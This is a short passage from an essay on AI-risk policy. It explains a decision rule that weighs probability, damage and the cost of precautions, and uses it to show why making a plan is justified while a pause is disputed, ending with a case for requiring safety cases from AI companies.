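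The rule also explains how people who agree about the danger can disagree about what to do. Erdil and Kokotajlo both think that civilisation needs a serious plan, whichever of their probabilities is used. Making a plan requires little sacrifice, so the rule supports it even at 10%. A pause requires far more, and it may remove less of the risk if it comes at the wrong time. Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause.

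High stakes can't replace evidence altogether. If D is large enough, even a one in a billion chance would justify almost any precaution, and someone could invent an equally remote disaster that the precaution might cause. Pausing can also do harm, such as delaying medical advances or giving less careful developers a lead, and these harms belong in K. So people who want burdensome precautions still have to show that p is more than a bare possibility. AI companies have the best evidence about their own models and can often easily collect more, which is a good reason to ask them for the safety case even when outsiders disagree about the forecast.
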